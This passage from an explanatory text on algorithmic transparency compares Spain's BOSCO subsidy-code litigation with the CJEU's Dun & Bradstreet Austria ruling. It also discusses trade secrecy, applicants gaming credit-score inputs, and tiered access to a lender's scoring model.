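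Secrecy prevents algorithmic transparency, because the bank can't publish its formula and also keep it secret. It doesn't affect explainability, because the bank's staff can understand the formula without publishing it. A right to explanation can be compatible with a good deal of secrecy, because the bank can tell an applicant much about one decision without disclosing the whole formula.

How much the bank can disclose without revealing its formula depends on the model. The letter with four counterfactuals and their scores would reveal this formula. One fewer missed payment raises the score from −1.0 to −0.2, so the penalty is 0.8 per missed payment. An extra €20,000 of income adds 1.0, or 0.05 per thousand euros. Five more years at the address also add 1.0, or 0.2 per year. The starting value can then be calculated from the applicant's three figures and score. A competitor who guessed that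 the formula was a weighted sum could copy it from one customer's letter.

The bank could leave out the scores and write only that an income of €48,000 or six years at the address would have been just enough, that clearing one missed payment would not have been enough, and that clearing both would have been. The competitor would still learn that a year at an address counts the same as €4,000 of income, but it would learn only that a missed payment counts the same as losing between €10,000 and €20,000 of income. One letter about a model with ninety inputs and hundreds of decision trees would reveal far less. The models that are easiest to explain are therefore also the easiest to copy, which gives lenders a commercial reason to prefer complicated ones.

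### The code behind a Spanish energy subsidy

Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills. They apply to an electricity supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO, a government program that checks whether they qualify. The supplier sees a green or a red flag and must follow it. A red flag normally comes without a reason.

Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked for the program's source code and documentation in 2018. The Transparency Council, which handles complaints about refused requests, made the ministry hand over the technical specification and test results but not the code. In 2019 Civio revealed errors that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio later told the courts that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and had demanded from large families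 a form of consent that no regulation required.

Two courts sided with the government. The second relied on a government report which, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), warned that attackers who knew the code could break into the ministry's systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and reach tax data.

Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, overturned both decisions on 11 September 2025. Its *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) treats access to public information as a constitutional right, which an authority may limit only where the limit is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The lower court had accepted the security risk without weighing it against the public's interest in checking the program.

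The judges agreed that copyright protects BOSCO. But copyright exists mainly so that creators can recover their investment, and the state had written this program to carry out a public task, with little intention of competing in a market. The risk of unauthorised copying did not justify refusing access to the code. The government could also reduce that risk, for example by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or by having it promise in writing to limit its use.

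The government submitted evidence that disclosing the code of any application makes its vulnerabilities more severe. The judges replied that a risk common to all software can't be enough to justify refusing disclosure, because then nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. They thought disclosure might even improve security, since officials take more care with code that others will read, and outsiders can find flaws early. Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, and BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data.

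The ministry's description of how BOSCO works was not enough because it didn't let anyone check, line by line, whether the program correctly translates regulations into instructions for a computer. Citron wanted the code of Colorado's benefits software for the same reason. The judges also gave weight to the lack of an independent authority to check such programs, so a government that created one might have a better case for withholding code from the public.

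Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) accurately reports that security and intellectual property no longer automatically prevent disclosure. Under the judgment, transparency may sometimes require access to a public program's source code, which leaves later courts to weigh each case.

At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code it had won access to, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. It had counted more than a thousand transparency rulings that Spanish authorities failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing to request other algorithms, including some that the social security and employment services use, and will record the arguments of authorities that refuse.

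### A secret score for a phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice case that produced the GDPR's standard for explanations, a phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a private company. Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. According to the judgment, the information it supplied even suggested that the customer had very good credit.

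An expert consulted by the Austrian court said a proper answer would contain the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the answer. Such a list could expose other people's data as well as the formula.

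The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as the standard. It held that a controller that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, not the controller, then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

Austria's data protection act generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the GDPR does not allow national law to settle the matter in advance in this way. Access and secrecy must be weighed case by case, and under recital 63 of the GDPR the result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

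### Why code was the answer in only one case

| | BOSCO | Dun & Bradstreet Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Spanish law on access to public information | Article 15 of the GDPR |
| Who may ask | Anyone | The person whose data the controller used |
| Who claims secrecy | A ministry | A private credit agency |
| What the applicant wants to find out | Whether the program follows the regulations | How the agency used one person's data |
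| What is not enough | A description of how the program works | The algorithm alone |

The Spanish judges ordered disclosure of the code because they found a description insufficient. The Court of Justice ordered a description, having found that an algorithm was not enough. The rulings are compatible because Civio and the phone customer need the information for different purposes. Civio wants to compare the program with the law, and with only a summary it would have to trust the ministry whose work it is checking. The phone customer wants to know what counted against them, which few people could work out from a formula.

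A household that gets a red flag could need both the source code and an explanation. Spain's data protection authority classed BOSCO as an automated decision under Article 22 in November 2024, so the household can ask how the program used its data. Seeing the code would not meet that request. The Tribunal Supremo likewise noted that the GDPR requires an explanation of a decision's logic but does not require access to source code, although it does not rule out such access.

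Civio's victory is also more useful because people wrote BOSCO's rules by hand. If the ministry had trained a neural network instead, Civio could have won the same order and learned much less about why widows were losing the discount.

### What a private developer can fairly protect

The reasoning about copyright is weaker against a bank or a credit agency than against a ministry. A private company competes in a market and may have spent years collecting loan records and testing models. If it had to publish its model, a rival could use it without paying for the research, and companies might invest less in better predictions. This is a good argument against publishing a whole model, but a much weaker one against telling an applicant which data the company used, since few rivals could rebuild a complex model from that.

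Security arguments against disclosure also depend on what a company would reveal. Passwords and details of network connections can help an attacker, but an applicant doesn't need them. How much a missed payment counts against an applicant is of little use to someone who wants to break into the bank's computers.

Developers also fear gaming, where people who know the rules change their answers or behaviour just to get a better score. The refused applicant is one point short of approval and, knowing the formula, could try to gain that point through any of the three inputs.

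| Input | Can the applicant fake it? | How can they change it honestly? | Does the honest change make them a better risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes, unless the bank asks for payslips or tax records | Earn more | Yes |
| Missed payments | Hardly, because other lenders report them | Pay on time until the old entries expire | Yes |
| Years at the address | Fairly easily, by giving a parent's address | Stay where they are | Probably not |

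The gaming argument fails for missed payments. An applicant who learns that each one lowers their score by 0.8, and then pays every bill on time for the next few years, has done what the bank wants. Applicants can lie about their income, but they already expect a lender to consider it, so secrecy conceals little. A liar who knows the formula and the cutoff can claim exactly €48,000, which attracts less suspicion than €90,000, but the bank's best defence against this is to check the payslip.

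Time at the address is the riskiest input for the bank to disclose. An applicant can gain the missing point by falsely writing six years on the form instead of one. Others might actually stay at an address to raise their score, even turning down a better job in another city. Staying would make them no more likely to repay, and if enough applicants did it, years at an address would stop predicting repayment. But tenants also have more reason to challenge this input than any other. An input that the bank can use only as long as applicants don't know about it is a poor basis for refusing them, so the bank should verify it or drop it.

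Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection. A driver who learned which patterns make Uber's systems suspect fraud could avoid them and keep cheating. Companies have good reason to keep such signals from the public, though not from a regulator. The Court of Justice accepted some risk of gaming in credit decisions when it suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result.

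### One refusal, three companies

Even a company willing to explain a decision may not have the information. The electricity suppliers in the BOSCO case can't see the reasons for the refusals they deliver. The Austrian phone operator refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet had done the scoring, and a loan can involve a third company.

Suppose a software company trains a boosted-tree model and sells it to a credit agency. The agency runs the model on its payment records for a loan applicant and sells the resulting score of −1.0 to a bank, which refuses everyone who scores below zero.

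**The software company** knows most about the model, including the training data and the test results. If it only sold the software and never handled the applicant's data, it is neither a controller nor a *processor* (a company that processes data on a controller's behalf), so it owes the applicant no explanation under the GDPR. Its duties come from the AI Act and are owed to its customer. If it is the system's provider, from December 2027 Article 13 will require it to supply instructions for use. If the agency markets the system under its own name, the agency becomes the provider. Article 25(4) will then require the two companies to agree in a written contract, over which the applicant has no say, what information and technical access the software company gives the agency.

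**The credit agency** has the applicant's file and produces the score. Because the bank follows the score, the agency owes the GDPR explanation under the SCHUFA ruling. It can see two missed payments on the file but may not know how the model's decision trees used them to produce the score. The Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to explain. If the agency invokes its supplier's trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, as it must when it invokes its own.

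However, the agency can't submit information it never received. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information from controllers and processors, so they may be unable to demand it from a supplier that is neither. Market surveillance authorities will be able to demand a provider's documentation under the AI Act, but in many countries they will be separate from the data protection authority and keep their own case files.

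**The bank** deals with the applicant and knows its own cutoff. The Consumer Credit Directive requires it to explain the logic, and Article 86 of the AI Act may require it to explain the system's role if it counts as the deployer. But if the agency sends only a number, the bank can truthfully say little more than that −1.0 is below the cutoff of zero.

Information can therefore fail to be passed on at either sale, leaving the applicant with a score that nobody they can reach can explain. Before buying the score, the bank should require the agency to supply the main reasons for it and the data behind them, and the agency should get matching promises from its supplier.

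The companies could also let others run the model without disclosing the model itself. The agency can change two missed payments to one, score the file again and report the result without looking at the model's decision trees. The bank could do the same if the agency accepted altered files. Unlimited queries would let a customer reconstruct the model, so the contract could allow a fixed number for each refused applicant. This is the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues proposed, with the bank or the agency entering the changes on the applicant's behalf.

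### Who could see what

One way to reconcile these interests is Pasquale's qualified transparency, in which lawmakers decide how much a firm reveals and to whom. The loan model could have five tiers of access.

| Who | What they could see | What protects the secret | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | That the bank scores applicants, the kinds of data it uses and its error rates | The bank keeps the weights and individual files | Check whether the published account is true |
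| The refused applicant | Their own data, the main reasons and tested counterfactuals | The account covers one case | See how the formula treats tenants as a group |
| Researchers and watchdogs | Results for many customers, and the formula where they need it | Vetting and a signed promise of limited use | Order the bank to change anything |
| The regulator | Whatever it needs for an investigation | Staff owe a duty of professional secrecy | Examine every lender |
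| A court | The disputed material in one case | Closed hearings and restricted documents | Act unless someone brings a case |

The law already provides parts of this. Under the DSA, researchers can get internal data from the largest online platforms, but they have no equivalent right to data from banks. The safeguards the Tribunal Supremo suggested for BOSCO would suit a watchdog that needs to read code but not publish it, though the order imposes none of them on Civio.

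An authority could also release part of a system. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) argued that the ministry had a legal duty to consider removing sensitive passages before withholding all of the code. As a fallback, Civio asked for only the part that makes the decision. It won access to everything, but releasing only that part might be a sensible compromise when a program's connections to other databases pose a real danger.

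Courts could follow the EU's rules for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. Under these rules, judges can restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. They can also publish the judgment with the secret passages removed. The Austrian court was considering these rules when it asked whether a company could show its secrets to the authority or court alone.

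If the bank told the refused applicant that its weights were secret, it would still have to give them to the data protection authority, which could compare the formula with the bank's letter and check whether the letter was true. Applicants may be unable to do this themselves. The Austrian phone customer received an explanation that contradicted the real assessment and had no way to prove it. After its check, the authority might decide that the applicant can see the counterfactual results but not the figure of 0.8. The formula's secrecy would not cover the payment record, because the Court of Justice treats the right to check one's own data as separate from the right to an explanation of the logic. An applicant could therefore discover that their record included a namesake's missed payments without learning any of the weights.

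Tiered access disadvantages the person concerned, who must rely on an official's judgement about evidence they can't see. The official may also be overworked. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more disputes about when and how companies should consult the authority, and a heavier burden on the authorities.

Delay may be the greatest benefit a company gets from claiming secrecy. The phone customer won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but it took more than five years for the Court of Justice to clarify what that ruling required. Civio waited seven years for its judgment and then had to press for the code. Somebody who needs a loan this month can't wait that long, so a company may benefit from raising a claim it expects to lose. Lawmakers could remove much of that advantage by requiring the company to hand disputed material to the authority by a short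 deadline and to send the applicant the undisputed part of the explanation at once.
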